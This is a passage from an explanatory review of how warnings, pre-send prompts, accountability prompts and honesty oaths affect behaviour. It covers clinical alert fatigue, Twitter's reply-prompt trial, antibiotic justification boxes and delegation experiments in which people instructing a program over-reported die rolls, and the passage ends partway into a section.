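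Clinicians may heed alerts more often when they see fewer unimportant ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, which had screened their interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. The hospitals differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

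It can be hard to tell whether people ignore warnings because of habituation or because the warnings are of little use. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, from October 2025, examined alerts about painkillers that may be unsuitable because of a patient's genes. Each additional alert made an override more likely, while clinicians were more likely to accept an alert if more than 409 days had passed since the previous prescription. This pattern fits habituation followed by recovery, but it could also arise because many of the alerts concerned repeat prescriptions, and a doctor has less reason to change a painkiller that the patient already tolerates. The researchers suggest letting clinicians silence the alert for a year, which would help in either case.

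Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from August 2025, describes one that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because a patient's record listed depression, even when the patient had come in for something else. Correcting the rule behind such an alert should help more than making the alert brighter.

Few hospitals have tested broader remedies well. A December 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, describes a medical centre that showed 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted it more readily. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, lists other options, including ranking alerts by severity and using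 software that learns which alerts each prescriber tends to override and hides them. The evidence for these options comes from single-site studies. Software that learns from overrides is also risky, because at the hospital with the kidney alerts it could have hidden the warnings that doctors were wrongly ignoring.

### Warnings that interrupt a task

People may read a warning and believe it, but carry on because they want to finish what they are doing. Akhawe and Felt cite a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had ignored a browser warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how often people ignore warnings at home, but many people at work also have a task to finish.

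Adding clicks doesn't seem to help much. Chrome required two clicks to get past its warning about harmful software and Firefox required only one, yet Chrome users continued past the warning more often. Of the Firefox users who reached the last step of the identity warning, 85% chose to continue. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks rarely change their minds.

People might pay more attention to warnings that appear at better times. Vance worked with Chrome's engineers to find moments when a message would interrupt less, such as after a video had finished. According to the security company Pindrop, people were significantly less likely to ignore messages shown at such moments. The Register (2016) noted that scammers could time fake warnings the same way. The method also works only for warnings that can be delayed. A browser can postpone an update reminder,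 but it has to warn about a harmful site before the page opens.

Doctors' reasons for overriding an alert can show whether it came at the wrong time. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often because they planned to recheck the patient's blood pressure. In another 14.6% of cases, they asked for a reminder at the next visit. An alert that appeared after the second measurement might suit these doctors better. An urgent alert could offer a safe way to finish the task, such as an alternative drug the doctor can order with one click.

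### Whether a face would hold attention longer

None of the warning experiments described here compared a victim's face with plain text, so they can't show which loses its effect faster. Vance and his team varied symbols, colours and movement, and the Carnegie Mellon experiments varied how people had to handle a line of text. The cigarette-pack trials are weak evidence that pictures lose their effect over time, because the shorter and longer trials also differed in other ways.

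The results on changing designs suggest that people will keep noticing a face for longer if it changes. A hospital record shows a different photograph for each patient, whereas a lamb printed on every packet of chops would soon be familiar. Even a new face each time might not help a clerk who has learned that nearly every claim flagged for a second look was decided correctly. The face would make the clerk think of the claimant, but it wouldn't make an error seem more likely.

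To find out whether faces keep their emotional force, an insurer could randomly assign clerks to see each claimant's photograph, the same stock photograph every time, or a line of text about the claimant. The trial would need to run for several months and compare how many wrongful refusals the clerks caught in the first week and in the last. It should also record how the clerks were coping, because if the faces did keep their force, the clerks might suffer some of the distress that drone crews report.

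## Prompts before a hostile message is sent

Someone who types an insult usually means to send it, unlike a doctor who orders a drug for the wrong patient, so a prompt before a hostile message works only if the writer changes their mind. Designers at Twitter (now X) thought this would happen fairly often, because people write many hostile replies in a burst of emotion, which researchers call a "hot state", and may regret them later. According to an article on Twitter's blog, the team also wanted to remind writers that real people would read their replies.

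### What happened to 100 prompted replies

The prompt worked in three steps:

1. When a user clicked "Reply", an algorithm estimated how likely the text was to contain threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks.
2. If the score reached a set threshold, Twitter held the reply back, showed the writer the draft and asked whether they wanted to review it.
3. The writer could send it unchanged, edit it or delete it.

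Users could still send the original with one click, so the prompt added only mild friction. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested it in a randomised trial from 26 February to 8 April 2021. All three worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the research. When a user first wrote a reply that met the threshold, Twitter randomly assigned them to a group that saw prompts or one that never did. The trial covered 219,052 users, and those in the prompted group wrote 212,848 replies that qualified for a prompt. Only English replies to other people qualified, and nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

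The researchers also compared 100 edited replies with the original drafts. If those 100 were typical, the outcomes were roughly as follows:

| What the writer did | Out of 100 prompted replies |
| --- | --- |
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Deleted it | 9 |
| Edited it and made it milder | 8 |
| Edited it but left it just as offensive | 13 |
| Edited it and made it more offensive | 1 |

Many of the edits did not help the recipient. Of the 100 edited replies, 23 had no change of substance and 18 only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Outside raters judged 34% of a larger sample of edited replies inoffensive. This means that, with the deleted replies included, about 16 of every 100 prompts prevented an offensive reply.

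Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the control group. The total number of replies they sent did not change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven people out of conversations.

### Why the company's 34% became 6%

Twitter advertised a much larger number when it introduced the prompt for English-language accounts in 2021. BBC's *Twitter tells users to be nice and think twice before replying* reports the company's finding, from tests the year before, that 34% of people revised their reply or decided not to send it. The equivalent in the randomised trial is 31%, since writers edited 22% of prompted replies and deleted 9%. This figure includes edits that only added an asterisk, and it leaves out offensive replies that never triggered a prompt.

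Users in the control group sent 6.20 offensive replies each but wrote only about 2.06 that qualified for a prompt. The limit of two prompts a day probably explains part of the gap. Users in the prompted group wrote about 1.94 qualifying replies each, 0.12 fewer than the control group. If 16% of these ended up deleted or inoffensive, that removed about 0.31 more offensive replies per person. The two effects add up to 0.43, close to the measured fall of 0.40.

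So the 6.4% understates how well the prompt worked on the replies it reached. Twitter could have reached more replies by removing the daily limit, but then its most hostile users would have seen the prompt far more often, and they were already getting used to it. Users deleted 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that.

### Later posts

The prompted users' lower number of qualifying replies suggests that the prompt affected more than the reply in front of them. The table shows how many people in each group wrote several qualifying replies during the trial:

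| Qualifying replies written | Control group | Prompted group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 2 | 41,532 | 39,731 | 4.3% fewer |
| At least 3 | 21,979 | 20,164 | 8.3% fewer |
| At least 4 | 13,885 | 12,294 | 11.5% fewer |
| At least 5 | 9,450 | 8,232 | 12.9% fewer |

In their discussion, Katsaros and colleagues say that 20% fewer prompted users wrote five or more qualifying replies, but their counts give 12.9%. They call the change sustained, though the trial lasted only six weeks. People who later wrote that many qualifying replies responded to their first prompt much like people who wrote only one, so even habitual offenders were open to reconsidering at first.

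Katsaros and colleagues had also expected prompted users to delete fewer posts afterwards, because they would have fewer to regret. They found no change in deletions, but their test was unlikely to detect one. Users deleted about 18 posts each, and the prompt prevented only 0.4 offensive replies per user. Even if users would have deleted all of those replies, the difference would have been only about as large as the standard error of the comparison.

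### False alarms and the people on the receiving end

Before the trial, the researchers had five people rate each of 1,929 replies that met the threshold, shown with the tweet it answered. Most of the five raters called the reply toxic in 95% of cases. At that rate, about 10,600 prompts in the trial went to people whose replies most raters would have found acceptable. The 95% doesn't show how much abuse the algorithm missed, because the raters saw only replies that met the threshold. Earlier versions were less accurate. In *tweeting with consideration* (2021), Twitter acknowledged that its algorithms had often failed to tell offensive language from sarcasm and friendly banter.

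The trial gives only indirect evidence about recipients. Prompted users sent 0.4 fewer offensive replies each, or about 44,000 fewer in total, so other people had fewer to read. Conversations also became slightly less hostile afterwards. When people outside the trial answered prompted posts, 2.9% of their answers were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the control group. But nobody asked the recipients whether they felt better treated, and masking a word with asterisks does not stop a reply from being insulting.

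A prompt could make some messages hurt more. For *Key to Kindness* (2024), Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had used a similar system. One said he would take a hostile message as more deliberate if he knew the sender had seen a warning and sent it anyway. Another worried that she wouldn't trust a suddenly polite message in the middle of an argument, because the politeness might have come from the software.

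### Testing the pause

Twitter's trial compared one prompt with no prompt, so it can't separate the effect of stopping from the effect of what the prompt said. Van Royen, Poels and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking before posting?*, came closer to separating the two. They asked 321 adolescents aged 15 and 16 about their intention to harass someone on a social network, before and after they either saw one of three reflective messages or just had to wait. The intention fell in every group, including the one that only waited. Answering the same question a second time may have contributed, and a stated intention is much weaker evidence than a message someone decided not to send. Still, the result suggests that a reflective message isn't always necessary.

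Warner and colleagues tested the pause in a simulation, on messages that people typed themselves. In it, 575 people in Britain used a phone keyboard to answer provocative conversations styled as WhatsApp chats or Twitter threads. If a draft scored as toxic, the keyboard showed a warning that the message "may be considered inappropriate". The warning appeared either during typing or after the person pressed "send", and it also blocked some people for 30 seconds.

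The keyboard flagged 203 messages. Toxicity fell with all the designs but did not change significantly in the group without warnings. When warnings appeared on sending, the 30-second wait made the final message milder by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The versions with and without the wait used the same kind of warning, so the wording can't explain the difference. When warnings appeared during typing, the wait made no detectable difference.

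Twitter's prompt resembled the weakest of these designs, a warning that appears when the user presses send, with no forced wait. One interviewee said that by then "you've already committed to it". A forced wait might therefore have prevented more hostile messages than Twitter's prompt did, but participants found it annoying, especially in fast private chats. Some disliked warnings during typing because they write angry messages to let off steam, without meaning to send them, and didn't want software reading them.

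Warner and colleagues also cite a test of "slow mode" on the chat service Discord, which limited people to one message every two minutes. The limit frustrated them, but they wrote more thoughtful messages. Slowing people down seems to help even when no algorithm has flagged their messages.

### Reminders about other people

The largest comparison of wordings found little difference in how well they worked. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) randomly assigned 4,081 Americans to see one of seven messages or none before they entered a copy of Facebook's newsfeed. One message asked them to consider other people's point of view, another to consider their own reputation, and another to let negative emotions cool down. The other four appealed to reason, personal morals, what other people do and what other people approve of.

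None of the seven messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The message about what other people do increased engagement with the most harmless posts, from an estimated 1.65 to 2.77 out of every ten, but left engagement with the most harmful ones at about 1.1.

This is a weak test of what a prompt should say. People read the message once, when they entered, and may have forgotten it by the time a post made them angry. Celadin and colleagues also counted every reaction, comment and share as engagement, so someone who told a racist to stop counted the same as someone who joined in.

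An experiment with replies from other users gives more support to appeals to empathy. *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025) describes work by Hangartner and colleagues with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic content. The users received either no reply or one that appealed to empathy for the victims, warned of consequences or used humour. According to the taxonomy, only the appeal to empathy was effective. But the replies arrived after the hostile post, and even a gently worded reply from a stranger also signals disapproval. The taxonomy also describes a Reddit test in which reminders of norms, appeals to civility and empathic replies all reduced aggressive comments. It attributes that test, which used an AI bot, to a 2012 paper, which seems too early, so its summaries need some caution.

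### Other platforms and AI rewordings

Katsaros and colleagues list Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok among the services that had adopted similar prompts, and say that none had published detailed results. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, tested a tool that warns Reddit users when a discussion is likely to turn uncivil. In a randomised experiment, people who saw the warning spent 9% longer on their drafts, though drafting time is only a proxy for civility. Most participants said the tool had helped them avoid fights.

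Newer systems suggest what to write instead. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people argue about abortion, climate change or immigration with AI bots on an imitation of Reddit. For a randomly chosen group, the AI model GPT-4.1 held back any comment that did not show intellectual humility, meaning recognizing that one's own knowledge is limited. It then suggested a revision, and the writer could post it, adapt it or keep the original.

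Among the 355 people analysed, those who received suggestions scored about 0.25 higher on a scale where an arrogant comment is −1, a neutral one 0 and a humble one 1. This difference is equivalent to one comment in four moving up a step. They posted about as many comments as the others and did not rate themselves as humbler afterwards.

However, the same model wrote the suggestions and scored the comments, so someone who pasted in its wording would probably get a better score whether or not a human reader noticed any humility. The participants also knew they were talking to bots, so their comments could not hurt anyone. The comparison group had neither a pause nor a suggestion, so it is unclear how much the suggestion added to the effect of the pause.

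Intervening after a message is sent has had less success. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to discuss them with a chatbot. The toxic behaviour of the 893 people in the experiment did not change significantly over the following month.

### Pause, judgement or sympathy

Of the possible causes of Twitter's 6.4% reduction, the pause has the best support, though these experiments don't show exactly how much each cause contributed. Waiting alone lowered the adolescents' intention to harass, and a longer wait made messages milder when the warning stayed the same.

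Fear of judgement probably contributes too. Writers learn from a prompt that someone, or at least an algorithm, considers their words offensive, and the asterisks suggest that some cared more about avoiding that judgement than about sparing the recipient. One of Warner's interviewees said he had tried to write so that the warning wouldn't appear again. Fear of judgement could help explain why prompted Twitter users later wrote fewer offensive replies, although some may have left an argument after deleting a reply and so had less occasion to write another. In Van Royen's study, one of the messages worked better on adolescents with a more sensitive behavioural inhibition system, which makes people hold back when they might be punished.

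Sympathy for the recipient is the least supported explanation for the effect of prompts before sending. One person told Warner and colleagues that the warning had made him feel "a bit of guilt", but guilt can come from breaking a rule as well as from imagining someone's hurt. A platform could test the role of sympathy by holding every flagged reply for ten seconds and showing the writer, at random, a blank screen, a note that other users may disapprove, or the recipient's name and picture. It should also ask recipients how the exchange felt, since a more polite message may not be much of an improvement if they think it is insincere.

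## Making people sign, justify or explain

Some Twitter users may have softened their replies because they feared judgement, although the prompt didn't require them to answer for what they wrote. An accountability prompt explicitly requires people to answer for their actions. For example, a hospital might ask a doctor to write down why a patient needs a drug, or a tax office might have people sign a declaration that their figures are true. Giving a reason is harder than signing, because the person may find that there isn't one.

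### When expecting to explain oneself helps

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how this expectation affects judgement. It can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it stronger. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that:

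- has views they don't know;
- wants an accurate answer;
- cares more about how they decide than about which outcome they reach;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

When people have to justify a decision to an audience whose views they know, the easiest course is to agree with those views. If they have already made up their minds, they tend to look for arguments that defend their choice. They have more reason to consider the objections to each option when they are told before deciding that they will have to justify their choice, and can't guess which answer will please the audience.

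Professionals also feel the pull towards agreement. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015), reviewing research on accountability at work, lists other studies that linked it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

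Many software prompts fail to meet at least two of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Suppose a benefit officer clicks "Refuse" and a box then asks for the reason. She has already decided and knows what sort of reason her supervisor accepts, so she will probably enter a standard sentence. The office could do better by telling her, before she opens the file, that a colleague will discuss some of the day's refusals and approvals with her. The timing in Arkin's responsibility advisor is partly right, because operators type their names before the mission starts, but they know what the military expects them to accept.

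The order matters even more if people can build a justification by selecting facts. If Holder is right about the Uruzgan strike, a form asking the Americans to justify it might have given them another reason to look for weapons and "flanking" movements. It would have been harder for them to use such facts to answer a request to list the evidence *against* a strike.

### Accountability in a flight simulator

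Cummings's case for accountability prompts draws on a flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on two kinds of automation bias. In an *omission error*, people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a *commission error*, they follow the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a companion study that gives an idea of how common these errors are. In it, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave wrong advice six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although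 they knew that the gauges were always right.

Students who had the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it, so the aim was to keep the aid and make people check it.

In the accountability experiment, some students expected to justify their overall performance, and others expected to justify the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable. Students held accountable for other parts of the task did not show the same benefit. A later thesis by Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance. The experiment also suggests that people take more care only with what managers ask them to justify. A claims office that makes clerks explain every late decision may get faster decisions but no more checking than before.

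The benefit was harder to find among professionals. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* pairs the research on students with a similar experiment on commercial pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. In a later analysis of the experiment, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation, so this doesn't show that making careless pilots feel accountable would improve their performance.

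Perhaps the experimenter's request added little for the pilots because they were already used to answering for their flying, whereas the students had no licence to lose. If that explains the difference, an accountability prompt should help most where people have not had to answer to anyone before, and experiments with students may not reliably predict its effect on trained professionals.

### Doctors who had to write a reason

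The strongest field evidence comes from doctors who prescribed antibiotics for illnesses such as colds, which antibiotics don't cure. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, note that this contributes to antibiotic resistance and can harm the patient. They followed up a randomised trial in 47 American primary care practices, with 248 clinicians. For 18 months, practices received none, one or more of three interventions:

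- *Suggested alternatives*: the software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- *Accountable justification*: clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic had to write a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they left the space empty, the record stated that they had given no justification. They could avoid the note by cancelling the prescription.
- *Peer comparison*: clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the "top performers", those with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing.

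The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits where the diagnosis didn't call for them:

| Group | Start of trial | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not significant |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

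The 7.0 points amount to one fewer unnecessary antibiotic for about every 14 such visits. That is a large effect for a text box, and it changes the potentially harmful act itself. The design also takes little time from doctors who are prescribing sensibly, because the prompt interrupted only clinicians who were about to prescribe an antibiotic of doubtful value, whereas an identity check slows everyone who places an order.

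However, the controls' rate fell by 11 points without any of the three interventions. All the clinicians had received education about the guidelines, and they knew they were in a study. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports an even larger overall decline in a smaller pilot trial, where prescribing for the target illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% and no single intervention had a significant effect. So few unnecessary prescriptions remained that the pilot had little chance of detecting an effect. A clinic that compared only its own rates before and after adding a justification box could therefore greatly overestimate the box's effect.

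The prompts stopped after 18 months. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives the rates a year later:

| Group | When the interventions ended | 12 months later | Advantage over controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | 14% | 12% | |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | Fell from about 8 points to 2 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | Fell from about 9 points to 6 |

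These starting rates differ slightly from those at the end of the trial. Only clinicians who had received peer comparisons still did significantly better than the controls, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

The relapse suggests that most doctors in the justification group had not changed their minds about antibiotics, or at least had not formed a lasting habit. But it also shows that the box kept prescribing down while it was there. The rate was still low after a year and a half of prompts, much longer than most of the warning experiments lasted. Linder suggested that clinics might keep the interventions permanently.

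The trial doesn't show why the box worked. Doctors may have worried about what a colleague would think of the note, or reconsidered when they tried to put a reason into words. Some may have found it quicker to cancel the antibiotic than to type. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the public note with a private one that takes just as long to write.

This success only partly fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The doctors knew what the guidelines recommended, so the prompt may have produced agreement more than careful thought. That was fine here because the guidelines were right about most of these patients. In an office where the expected answer is wrong, the same prompt could make errors more common. A clinic should also check whether doctors start recording a different diagnosis to avoid the prompt, which would improve its figures without changing what patients are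 prescribed.

The prompt reduced prescribing even though a doctor never sees the stranger who catches a resistant infection years later, and the prompt included no picture of that stranger. Accountability can therefore work where there is almost no moral proximity. This is a better result than Bandura's work would suggest, since he warned that responsibility restrains people only weakly when they can't see the harm.

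### Signing at the top of the form

Signing a form takes much less effort than writing a reason. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in the journal PNAS that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the beginning of a form than at the end. The idea was plausible, because people who sign at the bottom of a tax return have already written any lies, while signing at the top might remind them to be honest before they are tempted.

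The most impressive result came from odometer readings that customers gave on a car insurer's forms. Higher mileage can mean a higher premium, so drivers have a reason to underreport it. The claimed effect, as Collins gives it in *A default of disbelief*, was that customers who signed first reported 10.25% more driving than those who signed last, or about 2,428 more miles per car. Various government agencies moved the signature lines on their forms.

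*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on the same idea, with 4,559 participants, that found no benefit from signing first. The team, which included all five researchers from the original paper, also closely repeated one of the original laboratory experiments, with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and again found no benefit. They concluded that signing at the beginning was unlikely to be a simple way to make reports more honest.

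PNAS retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, as co-author Mazar records in *Living #100* (2023). By then, outside researchers had published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage data from the insurer. The failed replications matter more to designers than the fabrication, because they would have undermined the advice even if the mileage data had been genuine.

The claim that failed was about where to sign a form. Most of the dispute was over whether people should sign at the top or the bottom. The close replication had no group that didn't sign, so it couldn't show whether signing in either place is better than not signing.

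### What an oath should mention

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested honesty oaths in an online game with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Players earned money in a sorting task and reported their income, and the researchers took 35% of the reported amount as a tax for the Red Cross. Players could lie without punishment. Most first had to accept one of 21 oaths by ticking a box or typing it out, while a control group saw no oath.

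On average, players in the control group reported 82.3% of their income and those with any oath 86.2%. Some wordings did much better than others:

| What the oath mentioned | Income reported | Tax lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No oath | 82.3% | 21.9% |
| Only a promise to provide honest information in the study | 85.0% | 18.1% |
| Honesty when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 11.6% |
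| That misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 12.0% |
| That dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 13.0% |
| That honesty brings money to the Red Cross | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| That honesty shows compassion and empathy | 84.2% | 18.9% |
| Earning the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 21.2% |

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved reporting compared with no oath. These were the ones that named the income report, the ban on misreporting and the loss to the Red Cross. The plain promise and the appeal to compassion did not significantly improve reporting. Players seem to have responded better to a specific rule or loss than to a reminder of how compassionate people behave.

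*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024) supports the general conclusion in its title, but gives weaker evidence about which words to choose. The best oath beat the plain one by about 5 percentage points, but neither this difference nor any other improvement on the plain oath remained significant after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Predictions by the project's own researchers were almost unrelated to how the oaths ranked, so an organisation that wants a good oath should test several.

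Retyping the oath made little difference overall. Players who retyped it reported 86.7% of their income and those who ticked a box reported 85.8%, a gap that could be due to chance. Retyping helped much more in Adelman's hospital trial, probably because a doctor who has opened the wrong record wants to catch the mistake, while a player who underreports income does so knowingly. In the game, the oath's timing mattered slightly more than its format. Players reported 87.4% when the oath came just before the income report and 85.0% when it came before the sorting task.

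Two other papers offer evidence on whether such promises protect anyone in particular. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which future managers could send true or false messages to another player. Of the messages from those who had the chance to sign an oath, 41% were dishonest, compared with 56% from the rest. The evidence for the overall drop is weak (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test), but lies at the receiver's expense fell by more than half, much more than lies that benefited both players, which looks like concern for the victim. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a series of seven studies, suggests otherwise, because an oath reduced cheating but a commitment to another person did not.

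It is unclear how far these findings apply to serious decisions. The average tax due in Zickfeld's game was only about 24 pence, so participants had little to gain by lying. Isabel Thielmann, who worked on the study, warns in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that it is difficult to generalise from the game to real tax evasion. Zickfeld and colleagues cite several field studies of oaths against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud, which had mixed results or found no effect. Zickfeld's study also had no group that read the same words without promising anything, so a clear notice stating the rule might have worked as well as the oath. Young (2025) points out in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that Britain's self-assessment tax form already has a box to tick at the end, yet evasion costs the government an estimated £5 billion a year.

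An oath also works only on people who know they are doing wrong. A reviewer who believes a faulty record is accurate can sign in good faith.

### The moral crumple zone

Signatures also help an organisation decide whom to blame, which has little to do with preventing harm. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the machine and the organisation behind it.

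One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators thought it was closed because a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Accounts of the accident heavily emphasize the operators' errors. They did make mistakes, but the panel had misled them about whether the valve was closed, which was what they most needed to know.

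If those operators had signed an hourly statement that the valves were in the right position, the statement would have been false and the water would still have escaped. Investigators would only have gained a signed record of the error. This is the main objection to accountability prompts, and it applies especially when a machine recommends and a person approves. The company can say that a human made the decision, even though that person may have had twenty seconds to decide, a wrong record and a supervisor waiting for the next approval.

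Fear of blame can also lead people to protect themselves in ways that harm others. A doctor who fears having to explain a missed disease can order a scan that the patient doesn't need. If a benefit office investigates only wrongly approved claims, its officers can protect themselves by refusing doubtful claims. An accountability prompt should therefore apply to both kinds of error, or it may just shift the harm from one group to another.

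Defenders of accountability can reply that the antibiotic prompt plainly changed what doctors did. The objection would prove too much if it meant that nobody near a machine should have to give reasons. What the trial's doctors had, and the operators in Elish's example partly lacked, was real control over the decision. That control depends on three things:

- *Time.* The doctor could think before prescribing. The Patriot crews' ten seconds were too few to form a considered reason, let alone write one.
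- *Information.* The doctor could examine the patient and ask questions. A reviewer who sees only the record that produced the recommendation can't discover that the record is wrong, as with the school in Minab.
- *Power to refuse.* The doctor could cancel the antibiotic without anyone's permission. A clerk who has to meet a quota may be free to refuse one recommendation but not twenty.

A prompt can fail if any of these is missing. For example, good information is of little use to someone who will lose their job for acting on it.

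An organisation could test whether its reviewers have this control by mixing a few known errors into their work, with a safeguard that keeps the errors from taking effect. If it plants 50 errors and a reviewer signs 45 of them, the reviewer has caught only 10%, however carefully worded the reasons are. Before blaming the reviewer, the organisation should give a second group more time or a better source of information and see whether they catch more. It should also check what happens to people who often refuse to sign, since a reviewer who has seen a colleague suffer for refusing may sign everything.

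Some of the duty to explain belongs to managers. A manager who plans to allow twenty seconds for a review could be required to justify that limit in writing, before setting it, to someone with no stake in the speed of the work. This would meet more of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions than another signature from the reviewer would, and the manager has the power to change the limit.

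## How the way of instructing a machine affects honesty

People usually sign or justify a decision after a machine has recommended something. When they delegate a whole task, they make a choice earlier, when instructing the machine, and the interface affects how openly they must say what they want. Someone who tells a program to "minimise my tax" may get a false return without having asked for one.

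Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how much the way people instruct a machine affects their honesty. They ran 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Cummings had no experiment showing that people decide differently when they use different interfaces. These experiments show that they do, although the participants were deciding about a few cents rather than missiles.

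### Reporting die rolls through a program

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for every point reported, so inflated reports paid more. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents. The maximum was 60 cents.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program through one of three interfaces. In the second, with 801 people, those who had an interface could still choose to report the rolls themselves, and about half did. The table leaves those people out. The results of the two studies were very similar:

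| Interface | What participants did | People in each study | Honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Reported each roll themselves | 152 and 205 | 95% |
| Rules | Specified which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | 142 and 104 | About 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated or always 6 | 150 and 103 | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 and 99 | About 15% |

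The dial set a target for the total of the ten reports. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, used the same procedure and list the targets for the seven settings as 35, 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60. Suppose a participant picks the middle setting:

1. The real rolls are 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3, a total of 35.
2. The program changes randomly chosen numbers until the total reaches 48.
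3. It might report 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 6, 3, 5, 3 and 6. Six of these ten reports are false.
4. The participant receives 48 cents instead of 35.

The participant never stated a false number. To earn the same 48 cents through the rules interface, they would have had to tell the program to report every 1 as a 3 and every 3 or 4 as a 5.

The 15% figure may exaggerate the dial's effect. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people who clicked at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues got the same main findings when they compared reported totals, and random clicking can't explain why so many people chose the maximum. In Engelmann's experiment, 31% of those who saw the "accuracy" and "profit" labels picked the most profitable setting and 11% picked the honest one.

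The drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules surprised the researchers, because people who write a false rule can't claim not to know what the program will do. Perhaps people feel less like they are lying when they write a rule before the die is rolled than when they misreport a number they have just seen.

### A preview that didn't help and a label that did

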